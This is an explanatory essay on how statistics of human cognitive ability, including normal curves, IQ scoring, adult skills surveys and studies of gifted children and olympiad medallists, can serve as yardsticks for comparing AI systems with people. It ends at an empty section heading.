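# Ordinary and Exceptional Human Intelligence as a Yardstick for AI Forecasts

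## What does it mean to rank a mind against other people?

Forecasters often measure artificial intelligence (AI) against people. They may name the year in which an AI system will match a typical adult, an ordinary professional, or the best researcher alive, and each forecast depends on some view of how far apart those people are. Psychologists have ranked people by mental ability for more than a century. Much of their vocabulary, including the IQ score and the standard deviation, is now used in arguments about machines, although they developed it to compare people with one another.

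A single AI system can land at very different points on such a scale. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested it on standard sets of vision questions. It scored 82.7 at counting objects in pictures, where people had scored 94.0, so on that result alone it is below average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Astra scores 96.0%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that specialists in the relevant sciences average about 70%, so here the model looks like an expert. OpenAI also applied it to an old question about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart,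 until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped to bring it down to 186, which no person had done before, so "superhuman" is a fair word for that result.

All three labels are defensible, and none means much until someone states the task and the people. Small changes in the task can be enough to reverse a ranking. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial imagination, has one part with real scenes and another with simulated ones. Astra was more accurate than the human participants in every category of the real scenes, while on the simulated scenes people outscored all the base models. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is a rough one.)

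### The normal curve and the standard deviation

A graph of how many women in a large country are each height is shaped roughly like a bell. Most women are near the average, and the numbers thin out evenly on both sides. The idealised version of this shape is the normal curve, which appears when many small, independent influences add up.

Two numbers fix a normal curve completely. One is the average. The other is the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread. To compute it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. A person's position is then a count of SDs:

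z = (score − average) / SD

On a normal curve, about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. The height of the curve at z standard deviations from the average is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Because z is squared, the curve drops slowly near the middle and then very fast.

A percentile expresses the same position as a rank. It is the share of a stated group that scores below a given person, so someone one SD above average stands at about the 84th percentile and someone two SDs above at about the 98th. Near the top, percentiles crowd together (99.9, 99.99 and so on), and rarity is easier to read:

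| SDs above average | Score on an IQ scale | Rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 130 | about 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 | 145 | about 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 | 160 | about 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 | 175 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 | 190 | about 1 in a billion | 8 |

Each further SD above the mean increases rarity by a larger factor than the one before. A person at +3 SD is about 17 times rarer than a person at +2, and a person at +6 is about 290 times rarer than a person at +5. These figures come only from the formula for the normal curve. Whether real abilities follow the curve that far out is an empirical question.

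The table also has a limit at about +6.7 SDs, where the formula gives one person in 100 billion, roughly the number of people ever born. A forecaster who places an AI system at +10 SDs is still using a human unit, but has no person at that level to compare the system with.

### The reference group

An average, an SD and a percentile are all defined relative to a particular set of people, called the reference group. The same mathematical ability might put an engineer at the 98th percentile of all adults but at the 50th percentile of the engineers in her office.

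Claims about AI often don't specify this group, or use whatever group was available. Romero and colleagues complain that "human" scores often come from graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators or crowd workers, and that these samples tend to be rich, educated and Western. The vision results above have a similar weakness. Rasheed and colleagues took their human scores from the individual benchmarks, so the 94.0 for counting and the human score on another task may come from quite different people. On identifying cell types in tissue images, for example, Astra scored 23.8 and humans scored 82.0. Few randomly chosen adults could do this task, so the people who scored 82.0 were presumably trained.

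More careful studies still have to choose which people to include in the comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and players do well by solving them in few moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, played the games before launch. At its highest reasoning setting, and with OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions, Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. The median for each level counted only the players who finished it, so on levels where many people gave up, the baseline is somewhat better than the median member of the public.

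ARC Prize originally used a much harder baseline, the second-best human player on each level, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. This proved too strict because, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of moves out of reach however well a person played afterwards. If an AI system beat the median player but lost to the second-best, the same moves would place it below the old human baseline and above the new one.

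Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world as the reference group. They start from published results of school tests and reasoning tests, then ask a language model to estimate what share of all living people would answer each question correctly, accounting for differences in age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. The best versions of the method had low errors when checked on subgroups with known results. The result is still one AI system's estimate of how billions of untested people would perform. It helps most with questions about the typical person, while a comparison with working scientists needs a narrower reference group.

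### The general factor

People's mental abilities are related, which makes them easier to sum up in one number. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and later researchers found the same pattern across most kinds of mental test. Researchers usually give a large group of people many different tests and compute the correlation between every pair of tests. Nearly all the correlations are positive. Researchers then use factor analysis to find the single underlying variable that best accounts for this shared variation. Psychologists call that variable the general factor, or g.

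The general factor describes differences within a group, summarising who tends to do better than whom. It leaves much of the variation unexplained, so a person can be strong with words and weak with shapes. Using it does not require believing in a single "intelligence organ" in the brain. It is very useful for ranking people because someone's result on a vocabulary test is some guide to how they will do on a test of number series.

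That inference is much weaker for an AI system. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that excel at some tasks and fail badly at others. The Indian Express article *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* quotes him as writing that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated". It also describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They advised him to walk. An adult who could solve olympiad mathematics problems would almost certainly not give that answer, so we can infer something about an adult's common sense from a mathematics score, but not about a chatbot's.

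Researchers have also run factor analysis on groups of AI models, with models in place of people. Romero and colleagues object that a population of models is a poor reference point because it changes so quickly. The factor that separates strong models from weak ones may also differ from the one that separates people.

### How a publisher makes an IQ score

Early intelligence tests for children divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age, which is where the word "quotient" in IQ comes from. This method makes little sense for adults, since reasoning ability does not double between the ages of 20 and 40. David Wechsler's 1939 test for adults instead scored people by how they compared with others their age, as modern tests do.

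A publisher first gives the test to a sample that resembles the population. Within each age group, it ranks the raw scores (the number of points each person earned) and turns each rank into a percentile. It then finds the point on a normal curve that has the same share of people below it, and converts that point to a scale with an average of 100 and an SD of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z

An IQ score reflects a person's rank within their age group, not how many questions they can answer. Suppose a woman answers 41 of 60 questions correctly and scores higher than 84% of her age group. That puts her one standard deviation above the mean, so her IQ is 115. If the publisher switched to harder questions and she answered only 29 correctly but still outscored 84% of her group, her IQ would again be 115.

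The bell shape of IQ scores comes from how the tests are scored, and is not by itself evidence that ability has that shape. The method also has few people to compare against at the top. A sample of 2,000 would contain two or three people at 145 or above and most likely nobody at 160, so scores in that range are extrapolated.

### No zero and no fixed step

An IQ score shows where a person ranks against other people. It isn't an amount of intelligence in the way that kilograms are an amount of mass, so a score of 140 doesn't mean that a person has twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. That ratio depends on the publisher's choice of 100 for the average and 15 for the standard deviation (SD). On a scale with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, which some examinations use, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half.

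Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as mass, where zero means there is none of the thing measured. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Similarly, an IQ of zero would be a very low rank, 6.67 SDs below average, rather than an absence of intelligence. Calling a person or a machine "twice as intelligent" therefore has no meaning on the IQ scale.

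Equal gaps in IQ points need not be equal gaps in what people can do, whereas a difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer. Imagine a test of 60 mostly easy questions on which the median person answers 45 correctly, a person at +1 SD answers 54 and a person at +2 SDs answers 58. The first 15 IQ points above the median correspond to nine more correct answers, and the next 15 to four. On a test of mostly hard questions, the second gap could be the larger one. People at these three levels would still get IQs of 100, 115 and 130 on both tests, so you can't tell from the scores alone whether the gaps in what they can do are equal.

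Scales with a real zero do exist for narrow skills. A psychologist can count how many numbers a person holds in short-term memory, and eight is twice four. The difficulty is that such counts do not convert into one another: nobody knows how many remembered digits equal one solved geometry problem. Romero and colleagues try to get round this by scaling the tasks, using the formula

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that succeeds at a task and B is a base the researchers fit to the data. With a base of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task for one in a thousand is at level 3. This gives different skills a common unit and a definite zero. But the unit is still rarity. A level-4 task is one that far fewer people can do than a level-2 task, and whether it takes twice as much of anything is as open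 as before.

### Three people to compare with

Comparisons between AI and people mostly use one of three yardsticks, and writers disagree about which of them "human-level" should refer to.

The median adult is the person in the middle of the whole adult population. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to using this person as its yardstick, but it leaves little room to measure further improvement. By November 2026, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, had scored 100% and the best models from Google and Anthropic more than 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder comparison with ordinary people. It consists of elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in families of four close variants, and the paper reports how often a model got a whole family right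 on every attempt. The five best models did so for between 80.5% and 92.4% of families. The test includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it targets models' weaknesses by design. Even so, it shows that a system can prove new theorems and still be less reliable at interpreting a photograph than one would expect an ordinary adult to be.

The median professional is the middle person in a particular occupation, who may be far from the population median at that work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used professionals as the comparison group. They showed experienced researchers pairs of AI safety research proposals and recorded which one they preferred in each pair. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. The 77% measures agreement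 among experienced researchers, so it is only a stand-in for the field's median member.

The best person in a field is whoever does the task better than everyone else alive. Using this yardstick doesn't require a sample of people or a distribution of scores, because a result that no human had reached, such as the new bound on prime gaps, is enough to pass it for that one task. It is the least stable of the three yardsticks because it depends on one person and on how many people have seriously tried the task.

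The gap in ability between the median adult and the best professionals matters to forecasters because AI progress has to cover it. A system that has just matched the median adult may overtake the best professionals soon afterwards if the gap is small, but could take many years if it is large. An OpenAI model of five years ago scored 55% on a set of simple math word problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. The company's models now solve problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve.

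## How is cognitive ability spread, and how rare is the top?

Publishers fit IQ scores to a normal curve, so researchers who want to know how ability is really spread have to use raw scores from nearly everyone in a population. The classic example is Scotland, where teachers tested 87,498 eleven-year-olds on 1 June 1932, more than 95% of the relevant children born in 1921 (Deary, Thorpe and colleagues, 2003, *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11*).

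The children took two easy picture tests, meant for pupils who could not read, and a 45-minute, 76-point written test of analogies, proverbs, arithmetic and codes. Deary and colleagues added up the points and rescaled the totals to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This rescaling does not change the shape of the distribution, so any departure from a normal curve remains visible.

### A longer tail at the bottom

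Johnson, Carothers and Deary (2008), in *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence*, examined two such surveys of Scottish children and found clear departures from a normal curve. The average was 100, but the most common score was about 105, and scores were more tightly bunched above that peak than below it. They explain the shape as the sum of two normal curves, a larger one for ordinary variation and a smaller one, centered on lower scores, for children with genetic or environmental conditions that cause intellectual disability. The smaller group lowers the average but barely changes the most common score.

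Results on fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, fit this account. *A Paradigm Shifting View of Intellectual Disability* reports that IQ is close to normally distributed among people with the syndrome. The syndrome seems to shift the whole distribution downwards rather than give everyone who has it the same low score.

Some of the Scottish asymmetry may come from the test. Its designers expected most children to get full marks on the first picture test, and easy questions separate weak pupils from average ones better than they separate good pupils from excellent ones. A harder test might have spread out the scores in the upper half. The evidence for extra people at the very bottom is stronger, because their presence has a medical explanation that doesn't depend on the choice of questions.

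Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, searched for large representative datasets and found ten. Most contained about as many gifted people as a normal curve predicts, or fewer, although some specialists in gifted education believe there are more very high scorers than the curve predicts.

The disagreement may come partly from different ways of scoring. Silverman (2009), whom Warne and colleagues cite as a believer in the excess, recommends using the old ratio of mental age to real age to find exceptionally gifted children. A six-year-old who performs like a typical 12-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200, but such children are far more common than a modern score of 200 would imply. The normal curve predicts the number of gifted children in a school district fairly well, but it is much less reliable at the one-in-a-million level, because even large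 datasets contain very few such people.

### Attempts at an absolute scale

Counting people at each rank doesn't show how much more able the top person is than the average one. One attempt to do better came from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who in 1960 published a model that places people and questions on the same line. In its simplest form:

odds of a correct answer = e^(ability − difficulty)

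When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the odds of a correct answer are even. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question, hard or easy. A one-unit gap between Ana and Ben therefore means the same thing whoever else took the test, which is an advantage over IQ scores. But the scale has no fixed zero. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and Ana's higher odds don't mean she is 2.7 times as able as Ben.

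The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a related but more flexible model for its tests of adults. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes a 500-point scale on which a person has a 67% chance of succeeding at tasks whose difficulty equals their score. Someone who scores 300 in literacy has a 95% chance of succeeding at a task rated 250 and a 28% chance at one rated 350.

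In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), published four years before his IQ test for adults, David Wechsler looked for a natural constant in human differences, like the constants physicists have for matter. He gathered some ninety sets of measurements, from body temperature to memory. For each set, he imagined 1,000 people ranked from lowest to highest, dropped the first and last as possible errors, and divided the 999th person's value by the 2nd person's.

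Stephenson reported in a 1936 review of the book that the ratios were surprisingly small. They were 1.28 for height, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump and 2.50 for card sorting. The highest ratio in the review's list was 3.81, for a difficult learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than is usually believed.

His ratio of 2.30 for IQ means little because IQ has no true zero, but ratios of speed are meaningful, since a person who sorts twice as many cards in a minute is twice as fast. On a normal curve, the 2nd and 999th people out of 1,000 are about three SDs on either side of the average, so a ratio of 2.5 between their speeds means that one SD is about a seventh of the average speed.

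Stephenson objected that almost everyone can sort cards, and that harder mental tests give much larger ratios between the highest and lowest scores. About 400 students a year took a two-hour intelligence test to enter University College London, and their scores ran from about 50 to 400, a ratio of eight, even though they were far more alike than the general public. He argued that a longer test and a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds, because the weakest would finish almost nothing while the strongest kept adding points. On a task that some people can't do at all, the ratio is infinite. Wechsler's narrow range is therefore poor evidence about difficult thinking, though it is good evidence about bodies and simple tasks.

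### Why the far tail is hard to measure

A test can't separate people who all get everything right, a limit psychologists call the ceiling. In the 1932 survey the top band of scores ran from 130 to 140, although a normal curve would put about 300 of the 79,376 children in the analysis above 140. Most IQ tests don't give scores above 160, according to the encyclopedia article *IQ classification*. Some large studies have much lower ceilings. *Thinking positively*, a study of the genetics of high intelligence, used scores in nine bands. The top band held 5% of people and covered all IQs above 125, so someone at 126 would have had the same score as the ablest person in the sample.

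IQ tests can also fail to distinguish between people at the low end. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* found that between 43% and 83% of participants, depending on the subtest, received the lowest possible standard score. On some subtests, that score covered all raw scores from 0 to 24.

Testers can partly solve this problem for children by giving a bright ten-year-old a test meant for teenagers. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, reviewed this practice and found sound theoretical reasons for it, including a higher ceiling, though the strength of the evidence varied. It doesn't help with exceptional adults, because publishers don't already make tests for an older and abler population. Harder questions wouldn't be enough either, because even a complete Scottish birth cohort would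 contain only about three people at 160 or above for a publisher to rank.

Measurement error distorts extreme scores in a predictable direction. Anyone's result depends partly on luck, such as a good night's sleep or a few lucky guesses. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than from luck. If true scores and errors both follow normal curves, the best estimate of a person's true score is:

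expected true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

If a woman scores 160 on a test with a reliability of 0.9, her expected true score is 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 154. The estimate is below 160 because people with a true score of 155 are more than ten times as common as people at 165, so she is more likely to be a person at 155 who had a good day than a person at 165 who had a bad one. The remaining uncertainty has an SD of 15 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 4.5 points, so her true score is probably between 145 and 163. This uncertainty greatly affects claims about rarity, because a score of 154 is five times as common as a score of 160.

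Good tests can have a reliability above 0.9. The Psychological Corporation's *WISC–IV Technical Manual #2* (2003) gives a reliability of 0.97 for the full score on a leading children's test, and 0.88 for the part that measures speed. At a reliability of 0.97, the woman's expected true score would be 158. But figures like 0.97 mostly reflect how closely scores on the parts of one test correlate, and scores on different tests correlate less. In the summer of 1932, researchers gave 1,000 of the Scottish children a second, individual intelligence test, and the results correlated at about 0.8 with those from the main written test. At that correlation, someone who scores 160 on one test should expect about 148 on the other.

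### The best of eight billion

If ability followed a normal curve all the way out, about eight people alive today would be more than 6 SDs above average, and one would be more than about 6.3 SDs above. The expected position of the top person is slightly higher, around +6.4 SDs (an IQ of about 196), because that person is sometimes far ahead of everyone else. With ten times as many people, the top person would be only about a third of an SD further out.

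Small errors in the assumed spread matter much more. If the SD were 14 points instead of 15, a score of 160 would occur once in 110,000 people instead of once in 32,000. Differences of that size do occur between real groups. Deary and colleagues found almost equal averages for boys and girls but SDs of 14.9 and 14.1, and boys made up about 58% of both the lowest and the highest bands. (Johnson and colleagues concluded that such differences in spread did not appear to account for sex differences in high-level achievement.)

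Even if accurate, the figure of +6.4 would measure only how rare the top person is, not how much that person can do, because it is calculated from the number of people and the formula for the curve. At card sorting, where one SD is about a seventh of the average speed, someone at +6.4 would be 1.9 times as fast as the average person. At a hypothetical skill where each SD doubles the amount of work a person can do, someone at +6.4 would do about 84 times as much as the average person. The two people are equally rare, so a forecaster who knows only their rarity can't tell which case applies.

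### What ordinary adults can do

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills gives a much more concrete picture of the middle of the distribution. It runs about once a decade and tests literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving", which means reaching a goal when the method isn't obvious and the situation may change. The latest round, in 2022 and 2023, tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, according to slides by Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills.

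The shares of adults below are averages across the participating OECD countries, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Each share comes with a task at that level of difficulty.

| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9%: find how long a code is valid in a very short text message from a bank | 8.6%: add up the moving boxes needed for five rooms, none needing more than ten | 7.7%: find the "Returns" page of a simple website and start a return |
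| 1 | 17.1%: find the number of bases for rental bicycles in a short brochure | 16.3%: add the distances for the three days of a bike tour | 21.5%: load three packages onto a truck to suit the order of delivery |
| 2 | 31.4%: find out how to order a recycling cart on a six-page website | 30.6%: put the three largest kinds of spending in order, using a chart in an app | 38.5%: choose which of four travel options meets a list of requirements |
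| 3 | 30.9%: decide which advertised benefits of online learning an employee's account supports | 30.6%: use hourly visitor numbers to decide when a zoo most needs extra staff | 27.3%: adjust a mix of fertilisers after a new one becomes available |
| 4 | 10.6%: find a statement that both a blogger and a scientist quoted in an article would accept | 12.2%: work out how long an electric car takes to repay its higher price in cheaper fuel | 5.0%: steer a simulated boat to harbour through changing winds and unseen obstacles |
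| 5 | 1.1%: the test has no tasks at this level | 1.7%: choose the right type of graph to relate pilots' flying hours to their pay | No such level |

People miss some tasks at their own level and complete some above it. An adult in the middle of a level gets roughly two-thirds of its tasks right.

The median adult is at Level 2 in all three subjects. Someone with the average literacy score of 260 has about a 70% chance of completing a typical Level 2 task, a little under 50% at Level 3 and about 10% at Level 4. So the median adult in these countries can't reliably work out when an electric car pays for itself, a task many office workers would regard as routine. A forecaster who pictures the "average person" as an average colleague is probably picturing someone well above the median.

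Around a quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in literacy, and around a quarter are in numeracy. OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18% are at that level in all three subjects tested. A newer OECD analysis finds that 31% of adults have low basic skills, according to *Nauja ataskaita apie suaugusiųjų įgūdžius* (2026), an article on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas. That is more than the share with low literacy or the share with low numeracy, so it presumably includes people who are weak in only one of them. Even among workers with postsecondary degrees, 18% lack solid foundational skills, according to Education Week's *Post-High-School Outcomes Vary Around the World* (2026).

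These results depart from a normal curve in the same direction as the Scottish ones. A normal curve with the survey's average and SD would put 6.3% of adults below Level 1 in literacy and 1.7% at Level 5, but the actual shares are 8.9% and 1.1%. Numeracy and problem solving also have more people at the bottom than the curve predicts and slightly fewer at the top. This check is rough because it compares averages over many countries with a single curve.

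Low scores also don't always mean low reasoning ability. People took the tests in a language of the country where they live, and the OECD's example is a British citizen in France who reads poorly in French but very well in English. Schooling and other circumstances presumably also explain part of the large differences between countries. In Chile, 53% of adults are at Level 1 or below in literacy, compared with 10% in Japan.

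### Why chess skill varies more than test scores

The graph question at numeracy Level 5 has a difficulty of 496, which means an adult needs a score four SDs above average to have a two-in-three chance of answering it correctly. Yet it only requires choosing which of four types of graph suits the data, and a student in a first statistics course could probably learn that in an afternoon. A task can have a very low success rate because few people have learned how to do it.

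Chess is an extreme example. Its rating system resembles Rasch's model, with an opponent in place of the question, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. The best grandmasters are rated a little above 2800, and an ordinary club player might be rated 1500. That 1,300-point gap means odds of about 1,800 to 1, and the club player would easily beat most adults. On Level 3 literacy tasks, by contrast, someone on the threshold of the top 1% has about 12 times an average adult's odds of success. The best grandmasters are much rarer than one person in a hundred, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

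Training is an obvious cause. Nearly every adult in a rich country spent years at school practising reading and arithmetic, while time spent on chess ranges from none to tens of thousands of hours. Reading was more like chess before mass schooling, when most adults could not read at all and the gap between a typical farmer and a scholar was enormous. The range of a skill can also change quickly. Lrytas reports that the share of Lithuanian adults with low reading skills more than doubled in a decade. Inherited ability can't change that fast, so the causes must be things like education, migration, ageing or how people approached the test.

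General scores are averages, so they can hide exceptional ability in one area. If a man is six SDs above average on one of ten tests and exactly average on the other nine, and the tests correlate with each other at 0.5, his overall score is only about 0.8 SDs above average. A chess rating measures a single ability like his, while an IQ score mostly averages it away. Test designers also leave out the subjects in which people specialise. The OECD's tasks require no specialised knowledge, according to *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*. This keeps the survey fair but removes the kinds of task on which people differ most.

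People also choose what to practise. A child who wins her first games is more likely to keep playing, join a club and find a coach, while children who lose tend to take up something else, so early differences grow, whether they began with talent or luck. Published ratings still understate the full range, because most people who would rank at the bottom have never entered a tournament.

General ability probably helps people learn chess faster, but without practice even a very able adult plays badly. When an AI system beats "the median human" at chess, its opponent is someone who has hardly played.

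## Are successful researchers exceptionally intelligent?

Research takes years of practice, as chess does, so a scientist's record doesn't show how able she was before she started. Some psychologists tested children and waited decades to see who became a scientist, and their results make successful researchers look like outliers. Others tested working scientists and found that many had high but not extraordinary scores.

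### Following very able children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the United States in the early 1970s. It recruited 12-year-olds who had done well on the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on the 320 most able participants. Before turning 13, each had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or at least 630 in verbal reasoning, a level that about one child in 10,000 reaches. They answered a survey at about age 33, and when they were about 38, the researchers searched online for their jobs, patents and publications.

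By then 44% held a doctorate, including those in law and medicine, compared with about 2% of Americans. About 15% held a patent, compared with about 1% of Americans. Tenure, a permanent academic post, was held by 7.5% at a research-intensive university. This is far above the rate for the general population, since only a small fraction of the 2% with doctorates ever get such a post.

Most of the 320 did something else. Many were doctors, lawyers or software engineers, one was a gunnery sergeant in the US Marines, and another ran regional operations for a chauffeur service. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that a similar group of 259 children identified by Duke University did a little less well, with 37% earning doctorates and 4.3% holding tenure at a research-intensive university.

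Lubinski and Benbow also divided a larger group of more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by SAT score at age 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the national top 5%. Even the bottom quarter did much better than the general population.

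High scorers also tend to stay in education longer, so their degrees might explain the patents. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) checked this by comparing people with the same highest degree, in a sample of 1,586 people in the top 1%. Among holders of bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at age 13.

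A thesis, Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, gives average early scores for people who reached different points in a scientific career:

| Later outcome in science, engineering or mathematics | Average SAT mathematics score before 13 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's degree | 575 |
| PhD | 642 |
| Tenure-track post outside the top 50 US universities | 659 |
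| Tenure-track post at a top-50 US university | 697 |

The last row has only 18 people, but the lowest scorer among them, at 580, scored higher than more than 60% of the whole sample. Patent holders averaged 626, a little below the PhDs.

These figures show that more ability helps even near the top, but not how much. Comparing the top 1% with the top 1 in 10,000 gives a rough estimate. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people in the top 1% for mathematics, of whom 4.1% had earned tenure at a major research university four decades later. In the two groups of one-in-10,000 children, 7.5% and 4.3% had done so. On a normal curve, the average member of the rarer group is about 1.3 SDs further above the mean, so the rise in tenure rates is gentle. The comparison probably understates the rise, because the rarer groups were about ten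 years younger when the researchers counted their posts.

### Olympiad medallists

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Among students from the same country and year, those who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) higher were about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a PhD in mathematics. On average, they also published about a third more mathematics papers and received almost 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

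The differences were largest for the greatest achievements. An olympiad gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. That figure is imprecise because only about nine of the 4,710 won the medal. But olympiad gold medallists continue to win it, including two of the four winners in 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, according to the contest's organisers, IMO (2026).

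An olympiad score reflects training as well as talent, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much it reflects each. They also found that opportunity matters a great deal after the olympiad. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) examines the winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics olympiad had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, which had the highest rate among ten leading universities. Yet people who had competed in any of the five main science olympiads made up only 5% of the prizewinners, partly because the contests were small when many of the winners were at school. A gold medal is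 an excellent sign that someone may do great work, but the lack of one is very little evidence that they won't.

### Testing people who are already scientists

In the 1960s John Gibson and Phyllis Light gave a standard adult IQ test to academics at the University of Cambridge. Gibson later reported that the scientists' scores averaged 126.5, which is about the 96th percentile of adults. The scores ranged from 110 to 141, and 15% of the scientists scored below 118. About a quarter of all adults score 110 or more, so some researchers at one of the world's leading universities had scores that are common in the general population. However, the scientists were aged 25 to 34, and most had not yet established a reputation.

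Around 1950, the psychologist Anne Roe gave difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical tests to 64 of the most eminent scientists in the United States. Their median verbal score, converted to an IQ scale, was 166, which about one person in 185,000 would reach if scores followed a normal curve. But two experimental physicists scored only in the 120s on the verbal test.

Roe's converted scores can't be right as statements of rarity. Two geneticists and a psychologist each solved 27 of the 30 mathematics problems, which the conversion turned into an IQ of 194. On a normal curve, about one person in 5 billion scores that high, and the world then had about 2.5 billion people. It is not credible that three such people were in a sample of 64. The physicists who tried the mathematics test solved nearly everything, so it could not rank them at all. Roe herself warned that the conversion relied on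 assumptions that nobody had checked for her tests. Her results are good evidence that eminent scientists do very well on hard tests, but they give little indication of whether their IQs are nearer to 140 or 170.

Another famous case seems to suggest that successful researchers need not be exceptionally intelligent. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began searching California's schools for gifted children, and chose about 1,500 with IQs of roughly 135 or more. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez took the test but scored too low to be chosen. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children Terman chose won a Nobel. Alvarez was one of the eminent physicists whom Roe tested some 30 years later.

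The lack of laureates among the chosen children means little. If one child in a million wins a science Nobel, and Terman's children had 100 times the usual chance, we would still expect only 0.15 prizes among 1,500 of them. The two misses are more informative, since they show how badly a single cut-off on one test can fail. A child can easily drop several points on a bad day, and Terman's test was largely verbal, whereas physicists also draw on spatial ability. Lubinski and Benbow found that, among 563 very able children, adding spatial scores to SAT scores clearly improved predictions of the field in which they later did creative work.

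### Inventors, top earners and former prodigies

Testing a whole population avoids the problem of choosing whom to include. Finnish men take an ability test when they enter the army, and the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues linked the results to patents. About 1% of the men became inventors. Agarwal and colleagues report that scoring in the top 10% raised the probability by two to three percentage points. Agarwal and Gaule describe the overall relationship as significant but fairly weak. If 3% to 4% of the top tenth become inventors, that tenth supplies 30% to 40% of all inventors, and most inventors come from the other nine-tenths.

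Pay shows a similar pattern. The sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and his colleagues compared the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. High pay is a poor measure of research success, but the result shows that people who reach the top need not have the highest test scores.

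Successful researchers also aren't usually the ones who stood out earliest. In a 2025 review in *Science*, Arne Güllich and his colleagues compared the best young performers in sport, chess, music and science with the best adults, and found that they were mostly different people. Future Nobel laureates made slower progress early in their careers and worked in a wider range of subjects than scientists who won lesser prizes. This is evidence about early achievement rather than test scores, so a slow starter may still have been very able.

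### Does ability stop mattering above some level?

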